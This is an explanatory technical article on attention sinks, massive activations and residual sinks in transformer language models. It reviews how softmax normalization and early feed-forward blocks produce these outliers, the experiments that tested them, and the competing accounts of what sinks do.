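# Attention sinks and residual sinks in transformers: how outlier activations arise and what they do

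## What attention sinks, massive activations and residual sinks are

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all large language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. In a trained model, most of these numbers are of similar size, but a few are hundreds or thousands of times larger and appear in the same places almost regardless of the text's subject. Researchers distinguish three kinds of outlier. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention of later tokens whatever its meaning. A massive activation is an extreme value in one or a few dimensions (positions in the list) of a few tokens. A residual sink is a dimension that stays large on nearly every token.

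Engineers have mostly treated these outliers as a nuisance, because they make it harder to store a model's numbers in few bits. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the outliers have a function in the model, which is to set the size of all the other values through normalization.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts its input into tokens and looks each one up in a table of learned vectors. The vector has $d$ entries, or dimensions ($d$ is 2,048 in the models that Qiu and colleagues trained), and it serves as the token's first hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. A block does not overwrite the hidden state $x$. It computes an update and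 adds it:

$$x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))$$

The running total is called the residual stream. Most current language models use this layout, called pre-norm, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and the stream itself stays unnormalized. If one block adds 2,000 to a dimension, the 2,000 stays there until another block subtracts it. The older post-norm layout, which BERT (2018) used, normalizes the sum after every block.

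RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned number, the gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}$$

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm as a simpler version of LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. They guessed that LayerNorm works because its output does not depend on the overall scale of its input, and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary.

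Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that no entry of the normalized vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied. With 2,048 dimensions, normalization therefore reduces a value in the thousands to at most about 45 before it enters the next block. All dimensions also share one divisor, so a very large entry in one dimension makes every other entry smaller after normalization. Qiu and colleagues base their hypothesis of outlier-driven rescaling on this effect.

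An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn the normalized hidden state of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, converts these scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

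$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The attention weights for each query are positive and always sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The causal mask, $j\le i$, makes the first token unusual because every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. A final matrix combines the outputs of all the heads into the update that the block adds to the stream.

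The feed-forward block in most current models is SwiGLU. It computes two projections of its input, passes one of them through the swish function, multiplies the two entry by entry, and projects the product back to $d$ dimensions:

$$F(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{up}}x)\odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. Because the block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, its output can become very large.

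### Definitions and measures

An attention sink is a feature of the attention map, the grid of weights $A_{ij}$ with one row per query. On a plot it looks like a vertical stripe, since row after row puts its weight in the same column. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the stripe into a number. For each head they average the attention that the first token receives over a sequence of $T$ tokens,

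$$\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i1},$$

and they count the head as having a sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold. The sink rate is the share of all heads in the model that pass. Gu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 and sequences of 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would score about 0.07.

By this measure, the sink rate is 99.02% for LLaMA3-8B, 97.49% for Mistral-7B and 77.00% for the older GPT2-XL. The content of the text has little effect, since LLaMA3-8B still reaches 91.23% on random tokens. Repeating a single token throughout the input brings the first-token sink rate to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. All positions then have identical hidden states, including the massive activations, and attention spreads across them.

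Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.3, and the sink rate tends to fall as sequences get longer. Two sink rates are therefore comparable only at the same threshold and length. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a different test, in which the total attention a token receives must exceed the average over tokens by a large factor, for instance 1,000. Since every row of the attention map sums to 1, that average is exactly 1, so only a text of more than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink at that setting. The survey also requires that a sink carry little information, which excludes tokens that draw heavy attention because they are relevant.

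A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream, at one token and one dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They require a magnitude above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In one layer's output in LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations in this model occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B they reach 7,100 and also occur on some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Because the threshold is approximate, some cases are borderline. The fifth-largest value in LLaMA2-7B is 157, which is over 100 but only about 800 times the median.

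The tokens with massive activations are usually also the attention sinks, but "massive activations" refers to a few entries in a hidden state, while "attention sink" refers to a column of attention weights.

A residual sink is a dimension whose values are large across tokens, so it makes a vertical stripe on a plot of tokens against dimensions, much like the one a sink token makes in an attention map. Qiu and colleagues chose the name because they found that such a dimension rescales the others during normalization, much as an attention sink does. To find residual sinks, they average the absolute value of each dimension over all tokens, layers and inputs, sort the dimensions by that average, and look for those well above the rest, without setting a numerical threshold. The closest thing to a cut-off comes from an earlier paper, *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which defines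 an "outlier feature" as a dimension with magnitudes of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens.

In two Llama models, the dimensions with massive activations do not count as outlier features. The 2024 study by Sun and colleagues applied nearly the same criteria and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in those dimensions.

Massive activations and residual sinks are easy to confuse because both involve fixed dimensions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) looks for massive activations using the ratio of the highest average magnitude of any dimension to that of the median dimension. In a standard model with 290 million parameters, the ratio is 28.3. But the top dimension is only 1.01 times as large on the first token as across all tokens, so it fits the description of a residual sink better.

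### Four models side by side

Qiu and colleagues ran the same inputs through four open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and DeepSeek-V3. They recorded the attention maps and the residual stream at every layer. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Strong, on the first token | Above 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423 of the first token | Dimension 1423, on most tokens |
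| Qwen3-Next | Weak | None; the largest value is 38.5 | Dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | In a learned parameter | None on real tokens | Present |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present | Present |

In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and large, though far less extreme, values on most other tokens. The clean separation between the two kinds of outlier in LLaMA2 is therefore not a general rule. The two kinds differ in how their large values are spread across tokens, and one dimension can show both patterns.

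Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current hidden state. The model's largest activation is 38.5, well below the threshold for a massive activation, but dimension 1572 consistently has larger activations than any other dimension across tokens.

GPT-OSS instead adds a trainable number to the softmax calculation of every head, as MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains, so that the weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to 1. Qiu and colleagues write in a figure caption that all the models show attention sinks to some degree, but in the text they write that GPT-OSS has none on real tokens. The statement in the text fits the design better, since the trainable number can take up the attention that would otherwise go to the first token.

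The entry "none" for Qwen3-Next also needs a qualification. Most of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens, and only some use full softmax attention. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied hybrids of this type, including Qwen3.5, which also gates its full attention. They found that the sink token's largest value still peaks just before the full-attention layers. In small hybrids they trained themselves, output gates on the full-attention layers greatly reduced these peaks but did not remove them. They did not examine Qwen3-Next, but it likely has a weak version of the same pattern.

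All four models have residual sinks, but only two have massive activations. In this small sample, the two models with massive activations are also the only ones with strong attention sinks on real tokens. But the two phenomena don't always occur together. In 2026 experiments by Sun and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model with rearranged normalization has a largest activation of 92, compared with 3,818 in the standard version, yet its sink rate is only slightly lower, at 42.0% compared with 46.0%.

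### How researchers found the outliers

Researchers first observed these phenomena in BERT. In 2019, they noticed that many of its heads put most of their attention on separator tokens and full stops, and suggested that this was a way for a head to do nothing. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for dimensions whose learned LayerNorm weights were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two dimensions in the base version of BERT, 308 and 381, met this criterion, and up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in them.

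Setting the 48 weights at those two positions to zero raised BERT's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random weights of the same kind raised it only to 2.31. This showed that the model depended on the outliers, but Kovaleva and colleagues did not know why the outliers arose. Much of their description is about damage. They wrote that the large values "distort" the space of word representations, which becomes relatively uniform without them.

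Dettmers and colleagues found the same sort of dimension while trying to store large models in 8 bits. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers affected every layer and 75% of token positions. A single sequence contained about 150,000 of them, in only six dimensions. Zeroing those dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing as many random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Because the outliers "ruin quantization precision", Dettmers and colleagues handled the six dimensions separately in 16 bits.

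The term "attention sink" comes from work on a memory problem. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and in a long conversation the cache outgrows the available memory. An obvious fix is to drop the oldest entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but fell to 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

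When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' meaning was not what mattered. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens in the cache permanently. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Removing the opening tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90. According to MIT Han Lab, the word "sink" comes from graph theory, where it means a node with incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

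Massive activations followed in 2024, and the term "residual sinks" in January 2026. Researchers still describe these phenomena as defects. Su and colleagues, in their survey, call attention sinks a persistent challenge that makes models harder to interpret and worsens hallucinations. In a talk at ICML 2026, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu says the outliers are "often treated as anomalies or quantization hurdles" but argues that they are useful.

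### What "functional" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "functional" means. In the weakest sense, an outlier is functional if the trained model uses it. Deleting outliers from a trained model tests this, and the evidence that the model uses them is very strong. In the 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, setting four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero made perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values left perplexity unchanged at 5.47, so the model depends on these values being present but not on their varying with the text.

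Such tests are weak evidence of whether a model could have worked without the outlier from the start, because the later layers have adapted to its presence. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions 308 and 381 in a BERT model after fine-tuning it to judge the similarity of sentences, and its score fell by 44.1 points. The score fell by only 1.6 points when they disabled the same dimensions before fine-tuning, which allowed the other weights to adjust.

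A stronger claim is that training needs the outlier or some substitute for it. Qiu and colleagues defend this claim, which only training runs can test. Vemula also offers evidence for it, from an experiment that splits the residual stream into two parts, one used as scratch space and a protected one from which the model reads its final answer. If outliers arise only because a single stream has to serve both purposes, the protected part should have no outliers. But a smaller outlier formed there, concentrated on the first token.

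This shows that training readily produces the outlier, but not that the outlier is necessary for training. In the same experiment, a model that normalizes its queries and keys reached about the same perplexity with a much smaller outlier and no concentration of attention on the first token. The extra normalization may be a substitute for the outlier, but the experiment cannot settle whether it is.

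The strongest claim is that no other mechanism can do what outliers do. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this claim for one type of task, in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error on this task arbitrarily close to zero only if it puts nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token whenever the trigger is absent. The proof depends on softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to 1. A model with ReLU attention, which has no such constraint, learns the task equally well without forming a sink.

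Qiu and colleagues do not make this strongest claim either, since they replace outliers with gates and get slightly better models. Their position is closer than their wording suggests to that of Sun and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that design changes can suppress massive activations or attention sinks without hurting language modelling, and who call the overlap between the two an architectural artifact. The remaining dispute is over the middle claim, especially which design changes count as substitutes.

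## Why softmax attention produces sink tokens, and what a head gains from them

Whether a design change can replace an attention sink depends on what the sink does. Much of this follows from softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one at every token. A sink absorbs the weight that the head doesn't need to put on other tokens. Researchers mostly agree on this but disagree about what the model gains from it. Proposed benefits range from switching a head off to marking tokens for later use.

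### How a sink rescales a head's output

Take a query at token $i$, and let $s$ be the weight it puts on the sink, here token 1. The weights on the other tokens then add up to $1-s$, and the head's output splits into two parts:

$$o_i = s\,v_1 + (1-s)\,\bar{o}_i, \qquad \bar{o}_i=\sum_{j=2}^{i}\frac{A_{ij}}{1-s}\,v_j$$

The vector $\bar{o}_i$ is the average of the ordinary tokens' values that the head would output if the sink did not exist, because dividing by $1-s$ removes the sink's term from the softmax denominator. If the sink's value vector $v_1$ is close to zero, the first part nearly vanishes:

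$$o_i \approx (1-s)\,\bar{o}_i$$

The sink then shortens the output without changing its direction.

Suppose that there are 99 ordinary tokens, all with a logit of 0 (the logit is the score $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_h}$ before softmax), and that the sink has logit $a$. The fraction of the ordinary average that survives is

$$1-s=\frac{99}{e^{a}+99}$$

With $a=0$, the sink gets 1% of the attention, like every other token, and the head outputs 0.99 of the average. With $a=4.60$, $e^a$ is about 99 and the output falls to half of the average. With $a=6.79$, it falls to a tenth. Each further tenfold reduction requires adding about 2.3 to the logit, and no finite logit brings the output to exactly zero. Longer texts need a larger logit for the same reduction. Against 9,999 ordinary tokens, a sink logit of 6.79 leaves 0.92 of the average, and reaching a tenth requires a logit of 11.41.

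The sink works as a default, and the same head can still attend to a relevant token. If one of the 99 tokens has a logit of 10 and the sink stays at 6.79, the relevant token receives 96% of the attention and the sink 4%. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, use the same set-up of one sink logit and a number of tokens at logit 0 in their theory of how sinks arise.

The derivation assumes a sink token with a small value vector, and several groups have found such tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues measured much shorter keys and values on the first token than on the others. The first token still draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which offsets its short length. This unusual direction comes from the token's massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports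 small value vectors on the sink tokens of LLaMA2-7B. Guo and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1-8B and call it a "value-state drain".

Gu and colleagues also tested this directly by training small models in which every head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73.34% of heads, no head had a sink on the first token, and validation loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model. When they fixed the value to a vector of length 20 along one dimension, only 1.51% of heads used the extra key as a sink and 25.88% used the first token instead, evidently because a sink that adds a large constant vector to the output is a poor place to put spare attention.

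### What happens without the sum-to-one rule

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to 1, removing that constraint should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other tokens. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of text.

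| Attention weights | Sum forced to 1? | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by its sum | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The third row is the important control. It keeps the sigmoid but restores the normalization, and the sinks return in greater numbers than with softmax. So the exponential function in softmax is not the cause. Gu and colleagues also tried attention with weights that could be negative, and found no sinks even with a form of normalization. Apparently sinks form only when the weights are both positive and tied to a fixed total.

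The sink rate assumes weights that sum to 1, so for the unnormalized sigmoid, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum when measuring it. This proxy shows how attention is distributed but not how much of it there is. A head with tiny weights everywhere could still register a sink if the largest of them fell on the first token. Because the proxy can overstate sinks in this way, the low figure is, if anything, more convincing.

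In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45.11% with softmax to 2.46% with unnormalized sigmoid, and massive activations did not form. Validation loss was slightly worse with sigmoid, at 3.10 compared with 3.07, which is the reverse of the result at 60 million parameters. The experiments stop at 1 billion parameters. They are strong evidence that normalization causes sinks, but weaker evidence about whether a large model loses anything without sinks.

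### Heads that do nothing

The simplest explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. A transformer adds each head's output to the residual stream at every token, but if a head responds to one particular pattern, that pattern is usually absent. Without a sink, the head would add an average of irrelevant values wherever the pattern is absent.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) developed this account in *Quantizable Transformers* by studying BERT. In two late layers of BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 97% of the outliers fell on separator tokens, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most outliers belonged to a head that put almost all its attention on these tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the product of attention weights and values was close to zero. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, with patches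 of uninformative background in place of punctuation.

Their explanation of the outliers starts from the fact that softmax never outputs an exact zero. To come close, a head needs a wide gap between the sink's logit and the rest, and the preceding layers produce extreme values to open that gap. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with a "clipped softmax", which stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

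$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The BERT models in this experiment read at most 128 tokens at a time, so a head that spread its attention evenly over a full input would give each token a weight of about 0.008. Clipping would set all of these weights to zero, and the head would output nothing without needing a sink. The largest value in the attention layers' output fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity improved from 4.49 to 4.41. The drop in the largest value depended on allowing exact zeros, since clipping only at the top, which allows weights of exactly 1, left it at 741.

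Clipping failed on OPT, which predicts the next token as GPT does. In the 125-million-parameter model, it reduced the largest activation from 340 to 63 but raised perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29, and a measure of heavy tails in the activations rose more than tenfold. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. The failure matters because most current language models are closer to OPT than to BERT. Their other remedy, a gate on the attention output, worked on both models.

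Guo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the same head can switch between being active and idle. They built an artificial language with a 64-character vocabulary and two rules. After most characters, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. A feed-forward block can learn the first rule by itself, but copying requires attention.

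A transformer with one layer and one head showed this pattern. At the three triggers, the head attended to the preceding character, and everywhere else it attended to the first token, whose value vector was small. When Guo and colleagues disabled the head, the model could no longer copy, but its predictions after other characters got no worse. They call the head "active" at the triggers and "dormant" elsewhere.

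Guo and colleagues then looked for similar heads in Llama 2-7B. Head 25 of layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but spreads its attention over other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero considerably increased the model's prediction error on code and barely changed it on Wikipedia. This is better evidence than an attention map alone because it shows that the head contributed little while attending to the sink. The test covers one head, which they chose because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret. They found many others that depend on context, often in ways that are harder to describe.

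### What the necessity theorem proves

A head that never had anything to add could manage without a sink, because training could shrink its value matrix to zero. But a head that is useful only at some tokens needs informative values there, and those values add unwanted output at the other tokens. The theorem in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* relies on this conflict.

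The task uses sequences of $L\ge 4$ tokens, each a vector with $n\ge 5$ entries. The first three entries label the token as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except that the first token's content is zero. The trigger sits at a random position $j$ after the first. The required output is zero except at the trigger, where it is the mean of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the first token:

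$$y^{(j)}=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)}$$

The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input.

The theorem covers a single softmax attention layer. For any positive tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss $\eta>0$ such that, in every model with a loss of at most $\eta$, the attention weight on the first token is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all non-trigger positions with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds regardless of how the model was trained.

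The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model with almost no error puts a fixed share of its attention on some ordinary token at a non-trigger position. Its output there must be almost zero, so the value matrix must map that token to almost zero. If this happens with positive probability, the matrix must do the same to a whole set of tokens, including two that clearly differ in content. When each of these two comes before a trigger, the correct means differ, but the model cannot produce both because the matrix has removed the difference between the tokens.

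The theorem does not cover ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. It applies to softmax and to any other attention whose weights sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weight on another token. The normalized sigmoid attention of Gu and colleagues meets both conditions, and it produced sinks.

The theorem covers only models much simpler than real language models. They consist only of attention, with one head per layer, and have no residual stream, normalization or feed-forward blocks. The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers, where it covers only a sink in at least one layer at some non-trigger position, and only when the trigger comes third or later. In experiments on models with residual connections and up to four layers and four heads, many heads formed strong sinks, but one head in a model that had solved the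 task put almost no attention on the first token.

The theorem also assumes near-zero error on every input. This is stricter than anything in language modelling, where training minimizes average loss and a little noise in the residual stream may do no harm. The theorem shows that a softmax head needs a sink if it must average its context when cued and otherwise output almost exactly zero. It doesn't show how many heads in a language model must do both, though the heads that Guo and colleagues found make it plausible that a good number do.

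### A scaling factor or a constant bias

A head that does nothing is the extreme case, with $s$ close to 1. An and colleagues found that the attention on outlier tokens in LLaMA2-7B varies between 20% and 95%, depending on the head and the token. They propose that the sink acts as a context-dependent scaling factor, with $1-s$ setting how much a head contributes at each token. Bondarenko and colleagues had already seen something similar in BERT, where some heads divided their attention between punctuation and a few other tokens, and so made only partial updates.

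An older proposal is that sinks act as a bias, a roughly constant vector $s\,v_1$ that the head adds to its output. The two proposals correspond to the two terms in the formula for $o_i$, so the question is which term is necessary. An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2, each with about 124 million parameters, on 2 billion tokens each and looked for activation outliers in them.

| Change to attention | Adds a bias | Rescales the ordinary tokens | Activation outliers |
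|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Only through a sink token | Yes |
| Learned constant vector added to the output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned vector added, its size depending on the query | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned key and value inside the softmax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output multiplied by a factor computed from the context | No | Yes | No |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where both versions add a learned vector whose size depends on the query. The learned key competes with the real tokens for attention weight only in the fourth, and of the two, only that version prevented the outliers. The last row shows that scaling can prevent them without any bias.

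A result from Gu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they added a learned constant vector to each head's output, the sink rate was 17.53%, only slightly below the standard model's 18.18%. The GPT-2 experiment tracked extreme activations but did not report a sink rate. In the fourth version, the sink presumably still existed but had moved to the learned key.

Su and colleagues still defend the bias account in their survey, and even list the GPT-2 experiment as evidence for it. They also cite the KVSink study, which found that the sum of the sink tokens' contributions, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, points in nearly the same direction for every query. This is weak support, because with only one sink token the direction has to be the same. Multiplying a vector by a positive weight changes only its length. The training experiments indicate that the model does not need the sink to supply a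 constant direction, though the sink may well do so.

### Less mixing between tokens

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?*, examine how sinks affect the whole network rather than one head. Attention averages information across tokens, and each layer does this to representations that earlier layers have already mixed. With enough layers, tokens could become too similar to tell apart, a problem known as over-mixing. On this account, sinks reduce this risk by slowing the mixing.

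By the formula for the head's output, if the value of one of the 99 ordinary tokens in the earlier example changes, the output changes by $(1-s)/99$ times as much. This is 1% with a sink logit of 0, and 0.1% with a sink logit of 6.79. A disturbance has to pass through many layers to spread across the text, so the reductions compound.

One of their examples, which *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* reproduces, is a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. This head fits the over-mixing and no-op accounts equally well. Telling the two accounts apart would require showing that sinks depend on the amount of mixing across the whole network, for instance by becoming more common in deeper models or with longer texts.

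Gu and colleagues found no sinks when they let each token attend only to a small window of preceding tokens. This may be because less mixing was possible in those models, so less protection was needed, but the measured sink rate would fall whatever the reason for sinks. It measures attention to the first token over 64 tokens of text, and with a window shorter than that, later tokens cannot attend to the first token.

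### A bias toward nearby text

In their 2026 study that separated massive activations from sinks, Sun and colleagues suggest that a sink at the first token helps a head concentrate on nearby text by giving it an easy way to reduce the influence of distant tokens. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mainly to tokens close to the query.

To test this and other ideas, Sun and colleagues trained a series of language models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, trained on web text. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, total only 10 billion. They measure the sink rate with the same threshold and text length as Gu and colleagues, but count sinks anywhere in the first half of the text, not just on the first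 token.

To test the role of nearby text, they changed which of the model's predictions counted toward the training loss. A model trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onward has at least a thousand tokens of context for each one.

| Positions that count toward the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
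| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum length makes little difference, but leaving out the early positions cuts the sink rate from 46.0% to 13.0%, and then to 1.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are fundamentally a by-product of training on short contexts. But the model with the 1.2% rate trained on only half as many positions as the baseline and had a higher perplexity. When the number of positions stays at about 4,096, the sink rate is 8.0% if they start at 1,024 and 5.8% if they start at 2,048. Both rates are still far below the baseline, and perplexity is no worse.

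However, the sink rate was measured on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in the last four rows never received a direct training signal for their predictions at such early positions. The test therefore shows how their heads behave outside the conditions they were trained for. The same heads may have strong sinks at position 3,000. One hint of this is that the largest activations are up to eleven times the baseline's, and a model with no use for sinks would have little obvious reason to produce them. Measuring the sink rate at the positions where the loss applied would show whether these heads do form strong sinks there.

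A sink lowers the weights of all ordinary tokens by the same factor, so it cannot by itself favour near tokens over far ones. That preference has to come from the logits. Suppose a head gives a matching token nearby a logit of 12, the sink 10, and each of 4,000 distant tokens 0. When there is a match, the matching token gets 86% of the attention. When there is none, the distant tokens share 15%, instead of the 100% they would share without the sink. The sink does limit the influence of distant text, but it does so by taking most of the attention when the head finds no match nearby. This looks like the no-op account again, applied to heads that search nearby tokens.

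### Whether sinks carry information

All of these accounts treat the sink token as more or less empty, and there is good evidence for this. Gu and colleagues found that sink tokens have small values, and that replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one raised the sink rate from 18.18% to 27.03%. But Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks: A 'Catch, Tag, Release' Mechanism for Embeddings* that sinks carry information. They propose that a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, tags them by adding the same vector to each, and releases them into the residual stream, where later layers can find them by their tag. In their experiments, the tags carried information such as whether a statement was true.

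This is compatible with the finding that sink values are close to zero, because the approximation $o_i\approx(1-s)\,\bar{o}_i$ is least reliable when the sink is strong. If the sink's value is a tenth as long as the ordinary tokens' average value and receives 90% of the attention, it contributes $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ to the output, while the ordinary tokens contribute $0.1\times1=0.10$, so even a small sink value can make up almost half of the head's output.

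The information a tag can carry depends on which token is the sink. The first token attends only to itself, so its value cannot reflect anything later in the text. Its tag can only tell later layers that a token attended to the sink, and how strongly. A full stop in the middle of a text has already attended to the sentence before it, so its tag could also carry information about that sentence. The case for informative sinks is therefore stronger for punctuation than for the first token. The models with an extra key and a value of exactly zero reached the same loss as the others, so small models, at least, do not depend on tags from a sink.

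### Which accounts conflict

Most of these accounts can be true together. Scaling effectively switches a head off when $s$ is near 1, and it reduces mixing in the network when many heads use it at once. The accounts differ over why training favours sinks. If the reason is that sinks prevent over-mixing, a sink could be valuable even in a head that has something modestly useful to add, whereas under the no-op account it would not be. No experiment in these studies separates the two explanations.

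The bias and scaling accounts conflict because each identifies a different term of the same formula as the one the model needs. The training runs support the scaling account. Tagging is compatible with scaling if it is a second use of the sink. It conflicts with scaling only if it is meant to explain why sinks form, and the zero-value experiment is evidence against that explanation.

The sharpest conflict concerns context length. A longer text has more tokens to mix and more irrelevant values to suppress, so under both the over-mixing and the no-op account we would expect at least as many sinks in a model trained only on long contexts. The necessity theorem also holds for every length from four tokens up. Yet Sun and colleagues report that sinks nearly vanish in models trained only on long contexts. This would be a serious problem for the other accounts if it held at the positions where these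 models trained, but the reported rate was measured on the first 64 tokens and doesn't show whether it does.

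## How one early layer turns a token into a sink

A token can be a sink only if its key matches almost every query in a head, regardless of the text. In a 2026 study, Sun and colleagues traced how trained Llama and Qwen models produce such a key, working mostly on LLaMA2-7B. After the early attention blocks, the first token's vector points in a particular direction. An early feed-forward block produces huge values in a few dimensions when its input points in that direction. Normalization then makes the token's vector nearly the same in every text.

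### What sets the first token apart

Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so softmax has no effect on it and the whole attention block amounts to one fixed matrix acting on the token's normalized hidden state $\tilde{x}_1$:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{x}_1)=\Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\Big)\,\tilde{x}_1$$

Here $W_V^{(h)}$ computes the value in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps the head's output back to the residual stream. The matrix is the same for every text, and Sun and colleagues argue that it moves whatever token comes first toward the direction that triggers the feed-forward block.

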